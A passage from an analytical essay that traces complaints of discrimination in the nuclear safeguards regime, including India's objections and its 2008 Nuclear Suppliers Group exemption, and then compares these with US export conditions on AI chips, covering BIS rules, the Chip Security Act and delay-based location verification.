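| Israel | Dimona reactor, built with French help | None, apart from escorted American visits |
| India | CIRUS reactor, from Canada | None, only a promise of peaceful use |
| South Africa | Its own Y-plant | None |
| Pakistan | Its own centrifuge plant, with copied designs and purchased parts | None |
| North Korea | Its own reactor at Yongbyon | IAEA safeguards, which it ended |

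North Korea comes closest to being an exception. It had full-scope safeguards, and Fischer lists it as the second country caught violating an NPT safeguards agreement, after Iraq. From 1994 inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods at Yongbyon. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, then extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew immediately, because North Korea had acted openly, but none was able or willing to stop it. North Korea had built the reactor that produced the rods itself, so no supplier could demand it back.

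The record for inspected imports is good, but it is based on few cases. India, Pakistan and Israel have never opened their weapons programmes to outside auditors, so the evidence for those three is only that no diversion is known. The known misuse of inspected imports involved grams of plutonium, except for Iraq's order to seize its fuel and Taiwan's unclear plans for the opening in its fuel pool. All five countries that built weapons got the material from a plant that inspectors had never safeguarded or could no longer enter.

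## The charge of discrimination from India and other states outside the NPT

India's CIRUS reactor had no inspectors because India refused to accept them. In 1956 Canada asked for safeguards on the fuel it was sending, which made up half of the reactor's first load. According to Ozga, India replied that its word was enough and hinted that it could turn to the Soviet Union. Canada then pressed less hard, partly because it feared that France or Belgium would supply the fuel without safeguards.

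India said it objected on principle because the system was discriminatory. Other countries made the same charge, which came to include four complaints: inspectors visited buyers but not the weapon states, the burden fell hardest on poor countries, suppliers wrote the rules, and suppliers made exceptions for friendly countries. Some of these complaints are much better founded than others.

### Inspectors for buyers only

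The first complaint came before inspections began. In *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, a speech to parliament on 10 May 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, discussed the risks of unequal international control. An Indian parliamentary speech on Eisenhower's proposal, published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, argued that the UN could not control countries it refused to admit, and that the uncontrolled part of the world "may make all the mischief".

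India set out its case at length in a March 1960 note to the United States, now held at the National Security Archive. The United States had asked India to support the IAEA's draft safeguards rules at a board meeting later that month. India declined because the rules would apply only to countries that sought the agency's help, leaving industrial countries, which did not need help, free of controls. India said newly independent countries feared that outside inspection of something as vital as power production would cost them their independence, and that they could be reassured only if the great powers were treated the same way.

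Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, repeated the argument at the IAEA's general conference that September. According to the IAEA's record, he said that India "was not, and never had been, against the principle of safeguards". He objected that the states doing most to produce nuclear weapons would not be affected. The Ukrainian delegate added that the United States had offered four reactors for inspection but was withholding scores of others, some of them military. This was true, but the Soviet side was not offering any of its own reactors.

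India made the same case against the NPT. In 1967 its representative at the Geneva disarmament talks, V. C. Trivedi, compared the treaty's restrictions on peaceful nuclear work to apartheid. In May 1968 another Indian diplomat, Azim Husain, told the UN General Assembly's political committee that India could not sign because the treaty would keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons but let the five nuclear-weapon states go on making them. The treaty also denied everyone else the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, which Brazil and Argentina wanted too. Argentine diplomats described the treaty as the disarmament of the disarmed, and the Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro later called it an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. All three countries abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968.

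The suppliers' best reply was that inspecting a weapon state's power stations would not remove any weapons. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint that the rules gave states unequal status. The United States partly conceded this complaint when it offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection.

The first complaint is true of the NPT's text. India's remedy, universal inspection, was less convincing because the Soviet Union was not going to admit foreign inspectors in 1960. Waiting for equal treatment would have left imported reactors unchecked for at least another two decades. India also had a reason unrelated to fairness for keeping its nuclear options open, since China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964.

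### The burden on poor countries

Bhabha told the 1960 conference that safeguards must not fall on less-developed countries, which were in no position to threaten anyone with nuclear weapons. A week later, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1960), he called the proposed system non-discriminatory in form but "very discriminatory in practice". He particularly wanted safeguards to cover nuclear material but not equipment.

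In its note of March 1960, India argued that a reactor cannot produce a bomb without a continuous supply of nuclear material. It added that a country with enough industry to make a weapon could also build its own reactors, so safeguards on imported reactors would restrict only the countries that could not build them. India wanted to exempt uranium ore and concentrates as well, because many poor countries had their own deposits and would develop them, even at a higher cost, if imports came with onerous conditions. Until the great powers accepted inspection, India would agree only to safeguards on materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium.

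Bhabha made the same distinction in private. While India was seeking bids for a power station, he told a British official that he saw merit in safeguards on fissile material but questioned the need for them on hardware. The archive's description of this conversation, *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), records he also asked whether the conditions would put some companies off bidding. Britain insisted on safeguards for both the material and the hardware.

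The Indian proposal was flawed because it would have exempted both the CIRUS reactor, which was imported equipment, and its natural uranium fuel. India could not have built such a reactor quickly by itself in 1956, and CIRUS produced the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. Importing a reactor can save a country years of work toward a bomb, even though the reactor may not be enough to make one.

The suppliers also disputed Bhabha's claim to speak for poor countries. The British delegate, Michaels, said most of the less-developed countries had voted for the safeguards resolution in committee, and he thought only five or six of the fourteen countries against it were less developed. Brazil co-sponsored the resolution, according to the IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960). Taiwan's delegate also supported the rules and said transferring its American safeguards to the IAEA was a logical step.

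Earlier in the same meeting Bhabha had said, also correctly, that his side represented a large share of the world's population. The Soviet delegate pointed out that most of the supporters had nuclear agreements with the United States, and took this as a sign that they wanted to escape American inspectors. A simpler explanation is that they were already under inspection and did not find it very burdensome, though some may have been reluctant to vote against their supplier.

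Day-to-day inspection burdened rich countries most. A poor country with one small research reactor kept records it needed anyway and received a few inspectors a year, and from 1961 it could ask the IAEA to exempt a very small reactor from safeguards. Norway, a richer country, complained that safeguards would create extra work and hinder the movement of material between its reactors. Once the NPT was in force, inspectors spent most of their time at large plants in Japan and West Germany.

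Poor countries were at a real disadvantage because few of them could refuse a supplier's offer. A country with its own engineers and uranium could turn down an offer it disliked and build something itself, and India was one of the few developing countries that could do this. Bhabha told the conference that India could advance without help, and that its stand on safeguards did not depend on how they would affect India.

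### Rules written by suppliers

India had much more influence over the IAEA's rules than its complaints suggest. It was one of the twelve countries that revised the agency's draft statute in Washington in 1956. According to Fischer, its delegation devised the formula for allocating seats on the board, which guaranteed India a seat as the most advanced country in South Asia. India failed to postpone the discussion of safeguards until the agency was running, but it got a phrase added that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

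At the conference in New York that autumn, several developing countries likened the safeguards to neo-colonialism. They especially disliked a clause letting the IAEA require countries to deposit plutonium that they did not immediately need. Bhabha objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate every country that accepted the agency's help, though India would have one of the 23 seats. He also objected to safeguarding each new generation of material made from the last, because a country that accepted help at the start would never be free of inspectors. France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on the deposits, but the rule on later generations of material stayed.

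India had more reason to complain about how its proposal was handled in 1960. With Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia, it proposed replacing the draft safeguards with a voluntary system that each country would administer itself. The United States and its allies used procedure to prevent the conference from voting on the proposal. The Czechoslovak delegate complained that the board was writing the rules and would also review them. India and Ceylon took their proposal to the board in January 1961, but the board adopted its own rules that month.

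The complaint is much stronger against the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its seven founders met secretly in London without inviting any of the countries whose purchases they were discussing. Critics called the group a cartel. India, Yugoslavia and others in the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of states outside the Cold War blocs, said the suppliers were withholding technology that parties to the NPT had promised to share.

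The NSG's members agreed not to undercut one another on conditions, which limits a buyer's choices in much the same way as an ordinary cartel that fixes prices or divides up customers. They did neither of those things, and the West German sale to Brazil showed how hard they still competed. Michaels had said in 1960 that Britain was not trying to impose controls on anyone without their agreement, but a buyer's agreement means less when every seller offers the same terms. Canada's delegate, Wershof, was more candid and said that his country would have to reconsider its insistence on safeguards if other suppliers did not also insist on them.

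Developing countries tried to get a say in the rules for nuclear trade. In 1980 the IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, where buyers and sellers discussed common principles. It gave up in 1987 without agreeing on any, and a UN conference on peaceful nuclear energy also failed to agree on principles that year. The buyers wanted guarantees that suppliers would not change the terms of existing contracts, as the United States had done in 1978. The suppliers would not give up the right to respond to another nuclear test like India's.

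In practice, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) seldom refused countries that had accepted full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that almost all the licences NSG members denied were for countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined the NSG in the 1990s, after accepting such safeguards, and all three have since chaired it. The membership of these former critics makes the group harder to describe as a club of old industrial powers, but it did not give other buyers a vote.

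### Exceptions for friends

The suppliers made exceptions for friendly states before the IAEA had written its first general rules. The United States let Euratom inspect itself. Britain exempted Canada and the United States from its nuclear trade controls and made special allowances for Commonwealth members. Ozga reports that non-European states thought the supporters of safeguards were hypocrites. South Africa cited the Euratom concession when it rejected stricter safeguards for itself.

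The Euratom exception could be defended because Euratom had its own inspectors. American treatment of Pakistan is harder to defend on those grounds. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan because of its enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress allowed the aid to resume, although Pakistan was still enriching uranium. The United States cut off aid again in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

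Pakistan complained of unequal treatment within South Asia. It voted for the NPT in 1968 but would not join unless India did. It later offered to accept full-scope safeguards, or to sign the treaty, if India did so at the same time. India refused because the arrangement would leave out China. Pakistan risked little with these offers because it could be fairly sure India would refuse, but they shifted the blame for the deadlock onto India.

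### The bargain of 2005

India itself received the largest exception. It needed foreign uranium because its own mines could not supply its growing number of reactors, which by 2008 were running at about half capacity. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner, largely because of China's growing power. American officials also argued that India had kept its nuclear technology to itself, whereas Pakistan's A.Q. Khan had sold centrifuge equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

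On 18 July 2005 in Washington, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a deal. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would also continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, follow the NSG's guidelines for its own exports, and support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. In return, the United States would change its law and persuade the NSG to change its rules. India did not have to join the NPT or give up any weapons.

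The two governments announced India's separation plan in March 2006.

| Part of India's programme | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| 14 of 22 power reactors in operation or under construction | Under IAEA safeguards by 2014 |
| The other 8 power reactors | No inspection |
| CIRUS | Shut down in 2010 |
| Dhruva, the larger plutonium-producing reactor | No inspection |
| Two breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume | No inspection |
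| Enrichment plant near Mysore | No inspection |
| Future power reactors | Inspection only if India declares them civilian |

Six of the fourteen reactors were imported and were already under safeguards or would have been anyway because of their supply terms. India was therefore opening eight more reactors to inspectors while withholding another eight. It also withheld its existing stocks of plutonium and used fuel from inspectors, who could enter a reprocessing plant only while it was handling safeguarded fuel.

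Like the United States under its voluntary offer, India decided for itself which plants were civilian, but it had less freedom to withdraw them later. Under its safeguards agreement, a plant on the list would normally stay there until India and the IAEA agreed that it was no longer usable for nuclear work. The agreement's preamble mentioned "corrective measures" that India might take if foreign suppliers cut off its fuel, but did not explain what these were. Critics feared that India would use the phrase to remove reactors from safeguards.

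Congress passed a law in December 2006 that allowed the President to exempt India from the full-scope condition. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August 2008, but the NSG still had to agree.

### The Vienna meetings

The NSG's 45 members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August 2008 to consider an American draft that would exempt India, which any one of them could block. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland wanted changes. The main demands were an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews. The meeting ended without agreement.

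The members met again on 4 September. The United States lobbied the remaining holdouts at the highest levels, and on 5 September Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee publicly repeated India's commitment to its voluntary halt to testing. The members adopted the exemption by consensus the next day.

The exemption lets members sell items on the trigger list to India for use in civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. It refers to India's promises but does not say trade ends if India breaks them. Members can call a meeting if they are worried, and each can decide for itself to stop selling. The members that had held out against the exemption got some statements on the record, but very little of what they wanted was included in the text.

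India gained much more from the exemption than the suppliers did. Within months it was arranging to buy uranium from France and Russia, which would allow it to use more of its own uranium in the uninspected reactors. The suppliers got inspectors into eight more plants, whose operators would now have to account for material they could previously have used for weapons. This had some value, but India still had enough uninspected plants for any arsenal it was likely to want. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to civilian technology could reasonably ask what they had gained.

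The exemption also largely proves the fourth complaint. India's record as an exporter was much better than Pakistan's, so conduct did play some part. But India had used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in its 1974 explosion and had tested weapons again in 1998. A country with that record would not have received such an exemption without the support of powerful states.

### Pakistan's objection and India's membership bid

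Before the members met, Pakistan wrote in July 2008 to the governments on the IAEA's board and in the NSG, warning that the safeguards agreement could worsen the nuclear arms race in South Asia. It argued that imported fuel would let India use its own uranium for weapons, and that any exemption should set criteria that other countries outside the NPT could also meet. The United States refused to offer Pakistan a similar deal, citing Khan's exports.

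The demand for common criteria was fair, since a rule that names one country gives the others no reason to improve their conduct. Pakistan's chances would have depended heavily on how such criteria treated past exports.

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later, on 19 May. The members admit new countries only by consensus, and one factor they consider is whether the applicant complies fully with the NPT or an equivalent agreement. India argued that NPT membership was not essential, because France had belonged to the group for years before it joined the treaty.

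China led the countries that blocked India's application at the Nuclear Suppliers Group's meeting in Seoul in June 2016. At a special meeting in Vienna that November, China called for a "non-discriminatory" way to admit countries outside the NPT. India had used that word against the nuclear-weapon states since 1960. The group turned India down again in 2017, and in January 2019 China said India would have to sign the NPT first. Russia and the United States continued to support India, and President Biden restated American support in September 2021. When the 48-member group marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2025, India was still outside it.

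India can already buy reactors and fuel under the 2008 exemption, so membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group would mainly bring it status and influence over the rules. In June 2011, the members agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries in the NPT. India complained that they were taking back part of what they had given it. As a member, it could have blocked the change. Membership would also let India block Pakistan's admission, which helps explain why Pakistan wants the two applications considered together and why China is reluctant to admit India first.

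### Where resentment changed behaviour

India's resistance had its clearest effect on the terms of its own early deals. It obtained the CIRUS reactor without having to accept inspectors. In 1963 the United States tried to place the reactor's heavy water under IAEA safeguards, but gave up because insisting endangered the agreement on Tarapur. According to Ozga, the 1963 agreement applied safeguards to the American fuel but not to the equipment. That concession made little difference, because the IAEA's inventory for Tarapur later included the reactors.

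India could win such terms because suppliers were competing for its orders, and this competition probably mattered more than Bhabha's speeches. Britain resisted stricter rules on equipment partly because it had lost an Indian reactor order to Canada, which had offered laxer conditions.

The charge of discrimination had less effect on the IAEA's general rules. Indian and Soviet opposition delayed the first set until 1961 and helped keep it weak, but the opposition collapsed when the Soviet Union changed sides.

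India's 1960 note predicted that strict conditions would drive buyers to develop their own supplies, and this happened in several places. After Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India over the 1974 test, Indian engineers finished a second Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan and then built a series of their own. These reactors were mostly small, and many were late. Argentina built an enrichment plant. Suppliers had less influence over both countries afterwards, but independence also left India short of uranium, which brought it back to the suppliers in 2005.

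It is harder to tell how far resentment kept countries out of the NPT. India wanted great-power status and faced a nuclear-armed China, so it would have had strong reasons to stay out of even a fair treaty. Pakistan stayed out because of India. Israel has stayed out without relying much on the discrimination argument. Resentment probably mattered most in Brazil and Argentina, which had no nuclear-armed neighbour and still refused to join until the 1990s, though they were also wary of each other.

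Most of the countries that complained accepted inspection anyway. Yugoslavia protested about its American fuel and then signed the notes. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement attacked the suppliers at conferences but belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors. They had no domestic nuclear industry to rely on, and most did not want a bomb, so by refusing they would have lost nuclear assistance and gained very little.

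In May 2009, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, agreed to start negotiating a treaty to end the production of bomb material. Pakistan has blocked those talks ever since, and it cites the Indian exemption as one of its reasons.

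## The conditions now attached to exported AI chips

The conditions on exported AI chips come mostly from US export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations bind companies, including foreign ones, usually without any agreement with the buyer's government, whereas buyer governments negotiated and signed the nuclear conditions of supply.

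As of 4 December 2026, no American statute required exporters to fit AI chips with a way to check their location. Congress was close to passing one, and BIS had issued two relevant rules that year. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had just announced its own tracking requirement.

| Measure | Kind | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 rule, January 2026 | BIS rule | In force | Chinese buyers need security procedures and customer checks, and an outside laboratory tests the chips |
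| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | BIS rule | In force since 19 November | A licence before a data centre supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Cleared for a defence package that Congress had not passed | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips |
| Fleet Intelligence requirement | Nvidia policy | Announced 30 November, with no start date | Some foreign cloud firms must run Nvidia's tracking software |

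### Selling H200 chips to China

The H200 is an Nvidia processor one generation older than the company's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case. The buyer had to have security procedures and check its customers, and an outside laboratory had to test the chips.

The laboratory test can confirm that the chips are the kind the licence allows, but not where they are a year later. After delivery, the rule relies largely on the Chinese buyer's own procedures.

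These conditions may now apply to few sales. Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them, for example by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it was less settled whether those companies could use the same chips in a third country.

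The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The text calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.

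Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the group as the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

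"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP for each chip

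12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch estimates the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer may rent fewer than that without triggering the rule. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large training job between two buildings. Small rentals at unconnected data centres apparently aren't added together. The threshold therefore seems better suited to stopping large training runs than many smaller uses.

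The condition still applies after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of their capacity to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if that owner or operator is not American. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold when the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. BIS says those that do not may face export restrictions.

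The rule relies on companies knowing their customers, and no device on the chip checks any of this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier must tell the recipient about the licence requirement and ask whether the data centre's customers come from the listed countries. If the recipient cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. Suppliers cannot escape liability by avoiding certainty, because "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable.

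This approach should work reasonably well with large, established data centre operators, which would lose a lot if they were cut off from American chips. It is weaker against a customer that hides its owners behind a company registered elsewhere. The rule covers such indirect access, but someone still has to discover who the real customer is.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media site shows its users. BIS does not think these pose the same threat to national security. It may be difficult to confirm from outside that a rented chip is running a recommender system and not training a language model, so this exemption probably also depends on what the customer tells the data centre.

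BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries where it thinks diversion is unusually likely: Brazil, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

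Governments that tolerate evasion may also face consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to BIS. Malaysia was already planning its own checks in November, when its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The new rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration published in January 2025. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so much of the world can still buy advanced chips without an individual licence, unless the buyer or intended use triggers a narrower control.

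The remote-access rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS had advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything to the user, so the service fell outside its regulations. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed legislation to regulate such access. WilmerHale sees the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's powers.

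The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House of Representatives, four from each party, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, led the group with Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version.

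The bill defines the chips it covers by the classification numbers that BIS uses to sort controlled goods. According to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*, the original version would have the Commerce Department require these chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before anyone exported them, re-exported them to another country or transferred them within a foreign country. Because the rule includes transfers, a reseller in Singapore would have to comply as well as the firm that first shipped the chips there. But chips already abroad would apparently be affected only if someone moved or resold them.

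The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that chips be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms. In August 2025 the bill reappeared with looser terms as an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025). The amendment allowed one year and required only that chips be secured by a mechanism that "permits location verification," using technology that was feasible and appropriate at enactment.

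By July 2025, the word "mechanism" had become broad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that month, would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, with nothing added to the chip. The department could also accept a certificate from a company headquartered in the United States that all its chips were accounted for, provided the company kept them under continuous and secure control. It could also accept a timed signal between the chip and a trusted server, or approve other methods.

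These alternatives would make the requirement much easier to meet, because auditors can count chips without new technology. They would also make verification less uniform, since a chip can be checked by signal every hour, while an annual audit could leave a smuggler many months to move it.

The August amendment would also make the Commerce Department require companies with an export licence or other authorisation to report certain problems. The original bill called for reports of credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. A company that needed no authorisation to ship to a particular country might therefore not have to report anything.

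The original bill also ordered a one-year assessment of additional security mechanisms. This would let the government start with location and decide later whether chips should have further protections.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The vote suggests that neither party objected much to the principle, but neither chamber held a final vote on the bill. Supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

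MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill by only 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier.

By 4 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the final defence package, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed. They had also cleared the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

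The leaders had not yet released the package. According to Eastland, its Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The words "inventory monitoring" suggest that the package kept the more flexible approach of the July 2025 draft. If it also kept the August amendment's one-year deadline and became law at the end of December, the requirement would have to be in place by the end of 2027.

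Passage was likely but not certain. The White House often asks for changes at this stage, and in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove another chip measure from the defence bill. That measure would have given American customers first claim on AI chips before exporters could send them to China.

### How a delay can show where a chip is

The timed signal in the July draft relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server very quickly cannot be far from it.

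The chip first has to prove its identity, since otherwise another computer near the server could answer in its place. The manufacturer can put a secret cryptographic key in each chip. The server sends an unpredictable number, and the chip uses its key to produce a reply that only that chip could have made. The number is new each time, so replaying an old reply doesn't work.

The server, which is at a known place, measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. The signal has to travel in both directions, so the calculation uses half the delay:

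greatest possible distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre.

| Assumed signal speed | Calculation | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 | about 1,500 km |
| Speed in fibre | 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 | about 1,000 km |

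The larger figure is safer, because part of the route might use a radio link, which carries signals at close to the full speed of light. Either distance is only an upper limit, because the chip needs some time to compute its reply and cables seldom run in a straight line. If computing and network equipment took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than about 600 km away by fibre.

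If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in mainland China, because even the island of Hainan, off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km away. The reply would not show whether the chip is in a data centre in Singapore or one in Malaysia.

A slow reply is much harder to interpret. At the speed of light, a 50-millisecond delay means the chip could be up to 7,500 km away, so a chip answering a server in Singapore could be in Beijing. It could also be near the server on a congested network. The server can repeat the test many times and use the shortest delay, which congestion affects least. It can also compare its result with those of servers in other cities, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

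The method can therefore show that an owner hasn't smuggled a chip, but it can't prove smuggling by itself. Delaying the reply can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. A chip that doesn't reply may have been stolen, or it may be broken, switched off or kept offline for security reasons. In each case, someone eventually has to check in person.

The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret and the server being reliable. If someone else obtained the key, the server could be timing the wrong machine.

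Even a perfect location measurement shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. Chips in Singapore that are rented to a Chinese company would pass the location test, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer senators' questions about chips reaching China, Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software will let them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

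Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The company also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free, so the main burden on customers will be installing it and letting Nvidia see the data.

The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reads operating data from the processors and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

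The tool also works on older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without this cryptographic check. Proof of identity, the first step in a trustworthy location check, therefore appears weakest for the chips already in use in large numbers.

It is less clear how Nvidia will establish location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays, which would resemble the method above. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement will start. Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

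Nvidia can make customers accept the tool as a condition of doing business much faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can drop the requirement or make exceptions whenever it likes. It also earns money from the customers it is supposed to check, so the value of the arrangement will depend a lot on whether BIS tests the data independently.

The figure of 100,000 processors shows that Nvidia can install the software widely, but not how many of those processors are outside the United States or whether the tool has ever detected a diversion. Smugglers are also unlikely to be typical neocloud customers. A company that buys chips to ship them to China will not want to install tracking software, though its refusal may be a useful warning.

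### Smuggling and the dispute over feasibility

Smuggling of AI chips to China is well established. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), Reuters and other news organisations had documented that controlled chips were still reaching the country despite successive administrations' efforts to stop them. In 2026 American authorities were investigating a Singapore-based company for possible export violations.

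This evidence justifies looking for better controls, but it gives no reliable figure for how many chips are smuggled, because journalists and investigators know only about the cases that were exposed. Without that figure, it will be hard to tell whether a location requirement has reduced smuggling or only changed its routes.

Supporters of the bill emphasize the danger more than the numbers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, describes an "AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party and says the required measures would detect and prevent smuggling. The claim about detection is easier to defend than the one about prevention, because a location check can reveal that a chip has probably moved but does not bring it back.

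Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly technically infeasible. The physics behind the delay method is simple, and Nvidia's own announcement makes it hard to argue that companies cannot track chips at all. But installing a tracking tool on cooperative customers' servers is a poor test of how it would perform against someone determined to cheat, because those customers have no reason to deceive it.

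The sponsors worded the bill to make it difficult to argue that compliance is infeasible. The August 2025 amendment calls only for technology that is feasible when the bill becomes law, and the July draft accepted site audits as an alternative to electronic tracking. These provisions do not establish that any of the permitted methods would stop a capable smuggler. They also leave much to the Commerce Department, which could satisfy the same wording with a secure system on every chip or with little more than a yearly count.

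## Which parts of the nuclear system carry over to chips

A bomb needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium, so if inspectors confirm that every kilogram in a country is where its government says it is, they know that none of it is in a bomb. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but inspectors would learn much less from a complete count about what the owners are doing with them.

### Thresholds that go out of date

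The nuclear trigger carries over in part, because exporters in both systems need a rule for deciding which goods to sell only under conditions. The nuclear lists name reactors, fuel and specialised equipment. Their limits for material depend on physics, which does not change, so uranium enriched to 20 per cent is as useful to a bomb-maker today as it was in 1955.

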